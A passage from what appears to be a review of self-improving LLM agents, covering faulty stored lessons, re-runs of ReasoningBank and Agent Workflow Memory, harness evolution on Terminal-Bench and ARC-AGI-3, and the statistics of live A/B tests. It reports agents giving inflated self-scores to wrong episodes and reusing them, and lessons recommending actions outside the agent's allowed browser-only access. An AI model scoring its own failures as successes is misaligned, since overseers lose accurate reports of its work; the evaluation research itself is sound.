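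Nakayashiki tried two changes to the writing instructions. A three-sentence note asking the model to judge the decision by what it knew beforehand reduced the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. A single instruction for both successes and failures, which allowed the model to write that nothing needed to change, reduced it to 3.1%. Mistral Large 4 improved little or not at all. Its rate was 16.9% originally, 18.4% with the note and 15.2% with the single instruction. The experiment included no failures that meant a tool had really broken, so it did not test whether the same instructions might also stop an agent from noticing a broken tool.

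Another condition replaced the lesson with an unexplained order to use the worse tool on every run. Kimi K3 never obeyed the order, and Grok 4.7 obeyed it in 4 of 1,024 answers. Yet both chose the worse tool in more than 10% of cases after reading a lesson drawn from a chance failure. A developer who checks an agent's memory only by planting bad orders could miss this weakness.

### Copied records and self-scored results

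An agent that stores full records of past tasks, without drawing lessons from them, can also pass errors on. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that the more closely a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's answer resembles the stored answer, which they call experience-following. This helps when the stored answer is right, but when it is wrong, the agent tends to copy the error, and the copy can enter memory as another example.

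Using scores to choose which records the agent keeps can limit this, but the agent then depends on the scorer. Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for choosing records, testing them on three agents. One agent wrote code to query health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified network attacks. Most of the runs used GPT-4o-mini. The table shows success rates over 1,200 to 2,392 tasks.

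| Records in memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting set only | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Starting set and all new ones | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Starting set and those a model judge approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Starting set and those the answer key confirmed | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, and the third did almost the same either way. The judge helped a lot with health records, but the driving agent still did worse with it than the version that kept only its starting set of correct paths.

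Even where the judge helped, it accepted many wrong records. The health-records agent answered about 750 of 2,392 questions correctly, but the judge added about 1,780 records to memory, so at least 1,000 of them were wrong. Accuracy was still nearly double that with the starting set, perhaps because code that returns a wrong answer can still show the agent which tables to search.

Xiong and colleagues measured the harm from stored errors by running the driving agent with the same retrieved examples but with the correct path in place of each stored one. With either the store-everything rule or the model judge, the original agent fell further behind this corrected version as the run went on. With the answer key, it started behind, caught up, and was ahead after about 2,000 tasks. The widening gap is good evidence that errors accumulate through memory.

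The judge did more damage when it also controlled deletion. One rule deleted records that had led to poor results when the agent used them as examples. When results were scored with an answer key, the rule improved all three agents and raised success on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7%. When the judge scored them, success fell from 60.7% to 53.1% on network attacks and from 37.0% to 34.0% on driving. A judge that scores good answers as bad will delete useful records, and it will probably repeat the mistake when it scores the results.

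An agent that scores its own work can judge it with the same misconceptions that produced it. *Lessons from Luck* describes work by Asadolahi and colleagues on agent memories where the agents had no correct answers to check against, so they assigned their own rewards. The agents gave inflated rewards to episodes they had got wrong, then reused those episodes. A faulty lesson can then gain support without any luck, because the agent follows it, counts the result as a success and stores another example.

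But accurate scores would not have helped the refund agent, because its six successes with the web form were real. It could have learned that the tool was better only by trying it again.

### Lessons that defend a mistake

An agent can also see that an action failed and still write a lesson that recommends it. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) call this the self-confirmation trap in *Beyond Self-Reflection*. In their example, a rule forbids customers from using travel certificates to pay for reservation changes. The agent tries a certificate, and the system rejects it. The agent blames the order of its steps and stores advice to reorder them and try the certificate again.

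Zhu and colleagues count a lesson as a trap only if the task's rules or feedback show that the agent made an error and the lesson recommends or justifies that error, so an accurate note about a failed attempt does not count. Three annotators, who did not know which method had produced each lesson, checked lessons from simulated retail customer service. When the agent wrote lessons from its own single attempt, 22% were traps. The share was 16% for ReasoningBank and 11% for a version of it that compares four attempts by the same model. Every task in this sample had at least one failed attempt, so the shares may be lower in ordinary use.

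Their own method, Execute-Distill-Verify (EDV), works in three steps:

1. Two different models each attempt the task twice without seeing each other's work.
2. A third model compares the four attempts and proposes lessons, including when each one applies.
3. The first two models review every lesson separately, and the agent stores it only if both approve.

The models receive the task rules and tool feedback, but not the correct answers. With this method, 5% of stored lessons were traps.

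Zhu and colleagues also tested the review step on a fixed pool of lessons, 80% of which were correct. When both reviewers had to approve a lesson, 82% of the correct lessons and 12% of the wrong ones passed. Either reviewer alone approved about 32% to 40% of the wrong ones. If the reviewers made mistakes independently, both would approve about 13% of the wrong lessons, which is close to the actual 12%, so the two models shared few weaknesses on these tasks. Two copies of the same model might not do as well.

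Zhu and colleagues tested whether traps change behaviour by running new tasks on which the agent had retrieved a confirmed trap, with that lesson unchanged, removed or corrected. Each condition had 60 runs.

| Lesson | Runs that repeated the error | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

The model repeated the error in 30% of runs without the lesson and in 50% with it. These figures apply only to cases in which the agent retrieved a trap, and don't measure how often that happens.

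On new airline, retail and telecom tasks, an agent with EDV's lessons succeeded 85.1% of the time, compared with 81.1% with the four-attempt version of ReasoningBank and 76.4% with no memory. An agent with lessons it had written from its own single attempt succeeded 76.5% of the time, practically the same as with no memory.

The review step accounts for only a small part of EDV's gain. Most of the gain seems to come from the earlier steps, in which several models attempt the task and another model writes the lessons. On retail tasks that the models had already worked on while building the memory, review raised success from 87.1% to 88.6%. Adding a similar review to the four-attempt version of ReasoningBank raised it from 86.0% to 86.4%. Zhu and colleagues give no error ranges for these comparisons, and differences this small could be due to chance.

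### Discarding guidance after each task

Wang and colleagues propose Anti-Persistence, a design in which the agent stores records of its attempts and their outcomes, but no lessons. For each new task, the agent retrieves up to five similar records and either reads them directly, extracts useful actions from successes, writes a broader plan from successes, or writes warnings from failures. It chooses among these four options using a bandit rule similar to UCB1, based on results from similar tasks and with a small penalty for the extra model call that writing takes.

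The agent discards the written guidance when the task ends, so it can't retrieve a faulty lesson later. An error can still carry over to later tasks if the guidance leads to a bad action and the agent stores a record of that action.

Wang and colleagues tested three open models on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and science experiments (ScienceWorld). Each agent worked through ten rounds of 50 training tasks and was then tested on held-out tasks. Average success across the nine combinations of model and environment was 59.9% for Anti-Persistence, 53.5% for an agent that stored only records, 49.0% for one that stored only lessons, and 49.3% for one that stored both. Anti-Persistence used about 9.3 model calls per task, and the records-only agent used about 9.5.

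A more direct comparison changed only whether the agent kept its guidance for later tasks. The no-memory figures in the table come from the main experiment.

| Model and benchmark | No memory | Guidance stored | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3% | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3% | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4% | 92.7% | 96.0% |
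| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0% | 47.3% | 54.0% |

With Llama, storing the guidance wiped out practically all the benefit of memory. With Qwen, most of the benefit remained.

The smaller Qwen differences may partly reflect the choice of settings. Wang and colleagues tried changing the number of retrieved records, the number of past results behind the bandit's choice, and the speed at which old results lost weight. Every change from the defaults lowered success on ALFWorld to between 86% and 92%, below the 92.7% for stored guidance. If they picked the defaults using the same held-out tasks, the 96.0% is partly due to a winner's curse. The 28-point difference for Llama on ALFWorld is probably too large to explain this way.

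These results support discarding stored guidance, but they don't show that earlier errors were causing later ones. The guidance could also do harm because it fits the task that prompted it better than it fits later tasks.

Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether faulty lessons lead to more faulty lessons, by tracing which stored lessons were in use when the agent produced each record. They flagged a lesson if the success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on tasks that retrieved it than on tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings, new lessons were more likely to be flagged if they came from records produced while a flagged lesson was in use. The largest difference was 55 percentage points.

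This is weak evidence, because hard tasks could make both the old lesson and the new one look bad. A flag could also rest on only three tasks, where a 5-point shortfall easily arises by chance. Wang and colleagues do not report the group sizes. A stronger test would start two copies of an agent with the same memory, give them opposite outcomes on one task, and compare the lessons each had written after many more sessions.

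### Repairs on later encounters

The evidence for lasting benefits comes from an agent that stores lessons in a different form, as extra model weights. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) introduces the method, Self-Direction. After a confirmed failure, the agent reviews its attempt, writes up to 24 short examples of better behaviour, and trains a small adapter on them. The adapter adds weights equal to about 0.02% of the model's size and leaves the original weights unchanged. When a later task resembles the failed one, the agent loads the matching adapter.

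A second try can succeed by luck, so a success right after a lesson doesn't prove that the lesson worked. On GAIA, a set of 165 research questions, the agent solved 64 at the first attempt and 92 with Self-Direction. The same model solved 82 without lessons when it had three tries at each question. Self-Direction also allows up to three tries, although it used 2.1 on average. Retrying alone could therefore explain about 18 of the 28 extra solutions, leaving about ten for the lessons. The last of the three tries doesn't use an adapter, so some of Self-Direction's recoveries are plain retries.

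Repeated encounters are a better test. Kansal and colleagues report that Self-Direction nearly doubled the recovery rate across three encounters, compared with retrying. On Claw-Eval, which tests work with email, calendars and other office software, it raised average success from 64.4% to 73.3% and the share of tasks solved in all three runs from 51.6% to 64.6%. Tasks solved every time thus produced 88% of the successes with Self-Direction and 80% without it, which suggests that most successes were not lucky. However, each run repeats the whole procedure, including the retries, so these figures measure the consistency of the full system and not just of a stored lesson.

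It is uncertain how far this applies to written lessons. On GAIA, storing reflections in weights rather than in the prompt raised the success rate by 10.3 points. If Kansal and colleagues measured that difference from the same 92 questions, the agent solved about 75 with written reflections, which is fewer than it solved with three plain tries.

### Which lessons help

Correct content matters, but a wrong lesson doesn't always do much damage. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write pairs of skills for AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps. The two skills in each pair covered the same job, one with a correct rule and the other with an incorrect one. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 23% of 30 tasks without skills, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the incorrect ones. Compared with having no skills, it solved about five more tasks with the correct skills and about one fewer with the incorrect ones.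 The damage was greater in the trap experiment, where the lesson recommended a mistake that the model already tended to make.

A correct lesson can also harm tasks it doesn't fit. Kansal and colleagues found that loading an adapter from an unrelated task made the agent worse than having no adapter. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 screen new skills for a WebShop agent that stored its lessons, and success rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when they added the screened skills permanently to Anti-Persistence, success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. The skills had passed a quality check, so success may have fallen because the agent kept seeing them on tasks where they didn't help.

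Lessons can help with new tasks that are similar enough to the ones they came from. Adapters that Kansal and colleagues trained only on easier GAIA questions raised success on harder ones by 10.5 points. Three adapters trained on one type of office work raised success on another type from 75.0% to 87.5%.

The number of lessons an agent reads at once also affects its success rate. In a smaller test by Zhu and colleagues, an agent succeeded 78.1% of the time without memory, 82.5% with one ReasoningBank lesson, and 79.3% with three. With EDV's lessons, success rose from 86.0% with one to 88.6% with three. Each extra lesson is another chance to retrieve a bad or irrelevant one, which may be why three of ReasoningBank's unreviewed lessons helped less than one, though the test did not separate this from the effect of a longer prompt.

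## Repeated and re-run evaluations of published systems

Few studies of self-improving systems repeat the whole improvement loop to see whether it works again. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) read 114 studies, including some that change model weights. Ninety describe their system as recursively self-improving, meaning that its improvements should help it produce further ones. Of those 90, 60% tested the result on tasks not used in selection, but only 22% evaluated two or more reruns of the loop. The shares were 45% and 14% in a hand-coded random sample.

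A higher score in one run doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has improved. The run may have been lucky, the tasks may have come in a helpful order, or the agent may have had more attempts than the one it was compared with. Its changes may also help only on the tasks that produced them. In the summer of 2026, two research groups checked published methods for these problems, one using agents that take notes and the other using agents that rewrite their harness.

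### Two note-taking agents, run again

Ye and colleagues re-ran Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank. After a successful task, Agent Workflow Memory may write one workflow of two to five steps, such as opening a project's page, then its commit list, then its contributor list. The instruction for writing the workflow forbids including answers and details specific to the example.

ReasoningBank writes up to three items after each task, whether the task succeeded or failed. Each item has a title, a one-sentence description and one to three sentences of advice. The agent reads only the items that look relevant to a new task, whereas Agent Workflow Memory supplies every stored workflow.

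The original tests used WebArena, a set of 812 web-browsing tasks. Agent Workflow Memory raised the success rate from 32.7% to 36.3%, and ReasoningBank raised it from 46.7% to 53.9% on 684 of the tasks. Ye and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5-mini, and better browsing software, and their agent solved 54.8% of the tasks without any memory. Earlier work had relied on a judge model to decide whether each task had succeeded. Ye and colleagues instead gave the memory writer the actual result, which should have made good lessons easier to write.

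The evaluation also includes two more benchmarks: VisualWebArena, which has web tasks that involve images, and SCUBA, which has tasks in customer-management software. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs. An agent without memory treats each task separately, so its score is the baseline for every task order.

| Benchmark and task order | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
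|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, default | 54.8% | 54.1% | 56.3% |
| WebArena, first shuffle | 54.8% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| WebArena, second shuffle | 54.8% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| VisualWebArena, default | 54.9% | 54.5% | 55.6% |
| VisualWebArena, first shuffle | 54.9% | 52.4% | 56.0% |
| VisualWebArena, second shuffle | 54.9% | 52.9% | 56.4% |
| SCUBA, default | 29.7% | 28.0% | 31.1% |

ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points on WebArena in the default order, but the p-value was 0.23, so the gain could easily be due to chance. After three more runs of each version, the gain was 1.4 points and the p-value was 0.07. ReasoningBank may produce a small real gain, but it is much smaller than the published 7.2 points.

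The average combines very different results from different websites. In the first three runs, ReasoningBank gained 7 points on shopping tasks and 5 on GitLab, a site for hosting code, but lost about 5 on map tasks and 6 on tasks that span several sites. Some of the gains and some of the losses remained statistically significant after six runs, so a developer whose agent works on one site could see a clear benefit or a clear loss.

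Ye and colleagues suggest that memory adds less when the agent is already strong, but their own results with other models don't fit this well. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model used for ReasoningBank's published result, memory raised success only from 49.0% to 51.0%, although the starting score was just about 2 points higher than in the original test. With GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker agent, success went from 40.6% to 40.5%. The browsing software, the set of tasks and the source of the rewards also differed from the original tests, and any of these could have reduced the gain.

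A third method allowed freer editing. After each task, a reflecting agent could edit the system prompt and create files of skills and reference notes. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark of workplace tasks such as email and calendar management, success fell from 24.5% to 22.3% with GPT-OSS-120B and from 30.5% to 29.7% with GPT-5.4-mini. With only three runs, these small drops could be due to chance, but the results don't suggest that freer editing helps.

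Synapse, an older method that gives the agent records of past attempts as examples, did best on SCUBA, solving 33.2% of the tasks. This matches the earlier finding that stored records can work better than stored lessons, though here too the evidence is three runs on one benchmark.

### How much results vary between runs

On the 180 GitLab tasks, the best of three runs without memory beat the worst by 4.4 points. With ReasoningBank, the gap was 7.8 points. A researcher who ran the agent once with ReasoningBank and once without memory could, by chance, have found a large gain or a loss.

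Much of this variation comes from tasks that the agent solves on some tries but not others. Without memory, it solved 65.4% of WebArena tasks at least once in three tries, but only 43.3% all three times. For the 22% of tasks it solved once or twice, the outcome of a single try was partly luck.

Memory can add to the variation, since a lucky early result changes the lessons, which change later results. Ye and colleagues compared the standard deviation across runs for both methods on 12 groups of tasks, with and without memory. It was higher with memory in 17 of the 24 comparisons, lower in five and the same in two.

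If memory had no effect on variation, 17 or more of those 22 changes would be increases less than 1% of the time. But the comparisons are not independent, because both methods share baseline runs. On one group of SCUBA tasks, the three baseline runs happened to have a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, so both methods appeared to multiply the variation at least fivefold.

Single runs were unreliable with all three models, but the evidence that memory makes them less reliable comes mainly from GPT-5-mini. With the other two models, ReasoningBank increased the standard deviation in half of the comparisons (7 of 12 with GPT-OSS-120B and 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro).

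Repeating these runs is fairly cheap. One pass through all 812 WebArena tasks with GPT-5-mini cost about $25, so three runs with memory and three without cost roughly $150. More runs would still be useful, because the gap between ReasoningBank's best and worst results on shopping tasks grew from 3.2 to 8.0 points when Ye and colleagues went from three runs to six.

### The hidden curriculum

The default order runs from the lowest task number to the highest, and the task writers seem to have started with simpler tasks. In two of the three task sequences that Ye and colleagues plotted, the agent without memory solved about 75% of the first tasks but fewer than 40% of those after number 150.

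This order works as a curriculum because the agent starts with tasks it can mostly solve and has lessons from them ready when harder tasks arrive. Suppose an agent solves 80% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. It will solve about 16 of its first 20 tasks if all are easy, but only about 11 if half are hard. With the mixed order, Agent Workflow Memory would have fewer workflows, and ReasoningBank would have more advice based on failed attempts.

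With the tasks shuffled, ReasoningBank averaged 4.5 points below the agent without memory on WebArena, and Agent Workflow Memory averaged about 5 points below it. If shuffling had only made the stored lessons less useful, both methods should have scored about as well as the agent without memory, so the lessons must have lowered their scores.

The effect varied. On VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank did slightly better in both shuffled orders than in the default one. Ye and colleagues tested the other two models on WebArena in one shuffled order. In that order, ReasoningBank scored below the agent without memory, by 3.6 points with GPT-OSS-120B and by about 1 point with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

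Besides removing the easy-to-hard order, shuffling may make recent lessons less relevant to the next task, if the default order also places similar tasks together. Researchers could test this by shuffling tasks only within each level of difficulty, or by running them from hard to easy. Either way, a method that needs easy tasks first may perform worse in real use, because users don't send requests in order of difficulty.

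### When a failure teaches the wrong lesson

Ye and colleagues read some of the lessons to find out where the damage came from. Many recommended actions that the agent could not take. The agent worked only through a web browser, but ReasoningBank's instructions did not include this restriction, and the memory writer often advised using a site's programming interface instead. Other lessons told the agent to ask the user for confirmation, but no user was there to answer, so the agent could wait until it ran out of time.

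Unclear tasks also produced irrelevant lessons. One request read "I have jaw bruxism problem, show me something that could alleviate the problem." To pass this benchmark task, the agent had to find a mouth guard in an online shop. It gave medical advice instead, failed, and wrote a lesson about asking patients for their symptoms before recommending treatment.

In another task, the agent correctly answered that a customer had spent $0.00 on a certain day, but the scoring program expected "0" and marked the answer wrong. The agent then wrote a lesson to look for missing purchases under other accounts. Lessons like these can reproduce the error, as in the earlier experiments on memory.

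Ye and colleagues next showed the memory writer the scoring rules, the result for each rule and error messages from the browser, and told it to avoid advice about programming interfaces, outside websites and human confirmation. With these changes, ReasoningBank's success rate rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffled order, rose by 1.1 points in the second, and stayed about the same in the default order.

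They report that this recovered 31% of the loss. The share depends on how the loss is measured, because the two gains equal about a third of the drop from the default-order scores but 44% of the drop below the agent without memory. More than half of the loss remained unexplained on either measure. Scoring rules can also contain the right answer, which a deployed agent would not have, so the remedy may recover less in deployment.

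Yusen Hu (2026) reached a similar view of failures in a Carnegie Mellon University master's thesis, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*. Hu studied agents that meet each task only once, as they might when actions have lasting consequences and a retry is impossible. Hu started from Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), a method that adds experience from earlier tasks to a playbook that the agent reads later.

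Hu first tried giving the component that writes the playbook its own memory, so that it could get better at writing. One of the two versions started with experience from offline retries. On AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps, neither version reliably beat the ordinary method. With a smaller model, the version with memory wrote a much longer playbook and did worse.

AppWorld should suit this kind of learning because its tasks are related and reuse the same apps. Hu also tested ACE on Toolathlon, a harder benchmark with more varied tools, and found no consistent improvement over agents that did not adapt.

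An automated review then examined 74 Toolathlon tasks, comparing the benchmark's internal files with what the agents had done. It found problems with the benchmark in all 74 tasks, and also found evidence of a mistake by the agent in 35. In the other 39, the agent may have had nothing useful to learn about its own behaviour from the failed score. Hu chose these tasks because agents often failed them, so the result doesn't estimate how many Toolathlon tasks have defects. It suggests that an agent should find out why it failed before storing a lesson, and that it may need information about the scoring to do so.

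### How extra attempts can pass for a better harness

Harness evolution can also appear to improve an agent just because the search runs every task many times. Suppose an agent always solves 60 of 100 tasks, never solves 20, and solves each of the other 20 with probability 0.3 per attempt. It will solve 66 on average with one attempt at each task, and about 77 at least once with five attempts at each. If a loop edits the harness between attempts and counts every task solved so far, its score would rise by about 11 points even if the edits did nothing.

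Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested for this by giving simpler methods the same number of attempts. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks such as building software and repairing a damaged database. The original harness gave the model a single command-line tool and no memory. Each method could make five attempts per task:

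- Repeated sampling makes five separate attempts with the original harness.
- Refinement also keeps the original harness, but shows the agent a summary of its previous attempt.
- Harness evolution runs all the tasks, edits one shared harness, and repeats. It uses a published method called Agentic Harness Engineering, without the part that looks up existing harnesses from outside sources.
- Task-specific editing changes the harness separately for each task.

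The table gives average scores for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Without tests, the model itself picked the best of its repeated samples, while refinement and task-specific editing used their last attempt. With tests, a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

| Method | Without tests | With tests, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
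| Repeated sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Task-specific editing | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Without tests, harness evolution did slightly worse than a single attempt with the original harness. GPT-5.4's score fell the most, from 75.3% to 69.7%. The editing model could judge earlier attempts only by reading them, and it could not identify which had worked.

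With tests, harness evolution rose from 67.6% to 79.0%, but repeated sampling rose further without any edits. To judge the harness itself, a developer should compare single attempts, where the evolved harness scored 69.7% and the original 67.6%. That 2.1-point lead may be too high, because the loop chose its best harness using results on these same tasks, and Hu and Tang found that selection scores tend to be inflated.

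Wang and colleagues also list a single-attempt score of 82.0% for repeated sampling. That attempt had already been selected from the five using the tests, so the score is not comparable with the 69.7%.

How well refinement worked depended heavily on the quality of the feedback. It did worse than repeated sampling when the agent had to judge its own attempts, where a mistake in judging one attempt could mislead the agent on the next. It did better than repeated sampling when the agent could see whether its attempts had passed tests.

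Comparing harness evolution with repeated sampling at equal budgets on the same tasks leaves out one advantage of a better harness. Repeated sampling needs five attempts on every new task, while a developer can run harness evolution once and then use the result with one attempt per task. If the edits also help on tasks that the search did not use, the attempts saved over thousands of later tasks could justify the search.

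### Tasks the search had not used

Wang and colleagues split Terminal-Bench into 45 tasks for evolving the harness, 10 for choosing among its versions and 34 for the final test. The original and evolved harnesses both averaged 63.2% on the final test. With the evolved harness, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. Doubling the search to ten rounds did not help Opus, which scored 63.0% with the evolved harness and 63.3% with the original.

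This rules out a large general improvement but not a small one. If two harnesses get different results on a fifth of tasks, the earlier noise formula gives a typical error of 7.7 points for one run on 34 tasks. Averaging two runs with each of three models would reduce that error to about 3 points at best. The 10 validation tasks were also a weak basis for choosing a harness, so the search may have produced a better version without selecting it.

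The content of the edits may explain why so little carried over. Wang and colleagues read them and thought most were sensible. The edits added rules to the shared harness about producing a result early, copying fragile files before changing them, and rechecking the requirements before finishing. Some became code, such as a counter that reminds the agent to submit its work when it is running out of turns.

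But these rules mostly saved time on tasks the agent could already solve. Some hard tasks stayed unsolved because they needed difficult reasoning or depended on something outside the harness.

Task-specific edits often stored facts about one task. For a task that involved counting the tokens in a dataset, the edited harness included the dataset's column names and the correct way to count. These details turned a failure into a success but would help with few other tasks. Longer instructions could also distract the agent.

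The comparison covers one evolution method on one benchmark. A better harness may help little on Terminal-Bench, because a command-line tool and a short prompt are already enough for most tasks that current models can solve.

### Long games

Wang and colleagues therefore chose long games, where the harness might matter more. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small visual games, the agent must work out the rules and the goal by playing. The agent's score depends on how many levels it completes and how few actions it needs compared with a person. The agents started from VISTA, a harness built for these games that has reportedly achieved perfect scores with the stronger Claude Opus 5. Wang and colleagues used weaker models to leave room for improvement.

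Agents could take up to 2,000 actions in each of the 25 public games. One version kept its harness fixed, another could write and revise notes about the game, and a third could also create skills, tools and automatic rules.

| What the agent could change | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Notes | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Notes, skills, tools and rules | 77.5 | 38.2 |

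With Claude Opus 4.8, the version that could change everything won 19 games against the fixed one, lost four and tied two. With GPT-5.6 Terra, it won 18, lost six and tied one. Chance alone would rarely produce results this one-sided.

The agents got the most use out of tools. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about 11 per game and ran them about 130 times in total. One type compared two screens to show what an action had changed. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 11.8 with the fixed harness and 100 when it could write its own tools.

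Part of the gain came from having game notes, which were switched off in the fixed version. For Claude Opus 4.8, notes account for 16 of the 34 points. The versions had the same budget of game actions but may have used different amounts of computing, because thinking, inspecting the screen and running tools did not count as actions.

The gains were smaller on five longer games and simulations from the EdgeBench benchmark, where each agent had 12 hours. The harness could change after every three submissions or two hours, whichever came first. Average scores rose from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. Editing the harness helped in seven of the ten combinations of model and game, but this is weak evidence because each combination was run only twice.

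In both sets of games, the agent changed its harness for the game it was playing, and Wang and colleagues measured its performance in that game. They did not test whether a harness from one game helps in another. The results show that an agent can adapt well during a long task with frequent feedback. Adapting within a task is different from promoting a change that later sessions inherit.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the games suited harness editing because they were hard and unfamiliar and gave detailed feedback. Terminal-Bench differs from the games in all three ways, so the comparison can't show which of them matters. The Terminal-Bench test also used different models and a different starting harness.

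### Progress that appears when nothing has changed

Another way to check a reported gain is to apply the same procedure to an unchanged system and measure how much progress appears. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Phantom Gains* for training that alters a model's weights, and they call the result a measured null.

The untrained model, Qwen3-8B, answered each of 60 competition maths problems 128 times and got 25 of them wrong every time. In a second run, still without training, it got seven of those 25 right, each exactly once in 128 tries. A published measure of new ability counts problems that go from no correct answers to at least one. By that measure, the model had learned 28% of the problems that were previously out of reach.

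One such comparison is not enough to set a reliable baseline. Xu and colleagues paired 11 evaluations of the untrained model as "before" and "after" in every possible order, which gave 110 pairs. The rate of false progress averaged 17.6% and reached 36.4% in the worst pair. On the same measure, three runs of one self-training method scored between 16.7% and 36.4%, and another method scored 32.0%, all within the range for the untrained model. Training on answers from a stronger model scored at least 54.5%, so the measure could still detect a large effect.

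A stricter rule that required two correct answers would have removed all seven false gains in the first comparison, but across the 110 pairs it still indicated false progress 5.8% of the time. Xu and colleagues concluded that no simple cutoff was safe, so they pooled all the evaluations of the untrained model and tested each problem against that combined record.

Their percentages do not apply to agents with fixed weights, but their method does. The studies of agents already contain small examples of repeated measurements. Ye and colleagues found a 4.4-point gap between runs of the same agent without memory. Wang and colleagues measured GPT-5.4 mini with the original harness in two experiments and got 59.4% and 56.9%, even though each figure was an average of two runs.

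Researchers could measure false progress in a prompt-rewriting loop by running its usual rounds with a proposer that returns the current prompt unchanged. If these runs typically show a gain of 6 points, a 6-point gain with the real proposer is no evidence of improvement.

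## Live traffic and deployed systems

Each live conversation usually tests only one variant, so nobody finds out how the other would have handled the same request. One variant may also get harder requests by chance, which makes the comparison noisier.

### How many sessions a live test needs

Suppose the incumbent solves 60% of requests and the candidate solves 63%. The developer uses a two-sided test at the 5% level and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The number of sessions for each variant is

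n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / gain²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. In a live test the variances of the two variants add up, giving 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.473. With a gain of 0.03, n is about 4,100. A paired offline test with a variance of 0.1 per task needs about 870 tasks, because differences in difficulty cancel out when both variants attempt the same ones.

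| Success rates | Live sessions per variant | Paired offline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 70% | 350 | 80 |
| 60% and 63% | 4,100 | 870 |
| 60% and 61% | 37,500 | 7,800 |

A company with 1,000 support sessions a day could finish the 3-point test in just over eight days, but a personal assistant with 20 sessions a day would need more than a year.

A bad candidate also harms users during the test. One that solves only 50% of requests leaves about 410 more customers without a solution over 4,100 sessions.

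Many live tests are too small, and *Design of Bayesian A/B Tests Controlling False Discovery Rates and Power* (2023) describes insufficient power as a common and well-documented problem. Small tests also exaggerate the gains they detect. With 400 sessions per variant, the typical error in the measured gain is 3.4 points, and a candidate must show a gain of about 6.7 points to pass. A candidate with a real gain of 3 points can therefore pass only if the test measures more than twice that gain.

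Deng, Du and colleagues (2023) describe three other difficulties with experiments at Airbnb: delayed outcomes, sparse signals and diluted effects. A booking, for example, comes only after a series of searches and visits to listings. A support agent can avoid such delays by relying on immediate ratings, but it may then promote changes that produce replies that please people only until they discover that their problem remains.

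When a change affects only some sessions, averaging over all sessions dilutes its measured effect. Suppose a new refund procedure raises the success rate by 3 percentage points in the fifth of sessions that involve refunds. The gain across all sessions is 0.6 points, which takes over 100,000 sessions per variant to detect. If the developer counts only refund sessions, each variant needs 4,100 of them, which requires about 20,000 sessions of all kinds.

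### What website experiments show

Companies use A/B tests to try out changes to their websites, showing each version to a random group of visitors. The changes they then launch are the closest thing to a large record of changes promoted because of their scores on live traffic.

In *Winner's Curse*, Lee and Shen (2018) studied the bias in the total effect of launched features. Andrew Gelman discusses Airbnb's account of this work in *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse”*. The account starts from the rule of launching the experiments with significant positive results.

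Suppose a company tests 100 changes, of which 70 do nothing and 30 each add 2 points. Each measurement has a typical error of 1 point, and the company launches every change that beats the old version by at least 1.96 points. On average, it launches about 15 useful changes and two useless ones. Their measured gains add up to 47 points, but their real gains add up to 31. The useless changes account for 4 of the 16 extra points. The other 12 come from useful changes, because they are more likely to pass when chance raises their scores.

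Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, explain that this bias grows with the noise in the test and shrinks as the true effect gets larger. *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), a paper from Amazon, warns that the bias can distort spending when a company compares product groups by the measured effects of their launches. An agent could make the same mistake if it used measured gains to decide whether to run more trials on prompts or on tools. Gelman recommends a multilevel model, which estimates all the experiments together and pulls noisy results towards the average, much as the Bayes rule does for candidates.

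In *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, Berman and Van den Bulte (2022) examined 4,964 effects from 2,766 website experiments on a commercial testing platform. They estimated that between 18% and 25% of results significant at the 5% level came from changes with no real effect. At the 10% level, the estimate was between 28% and 37%.

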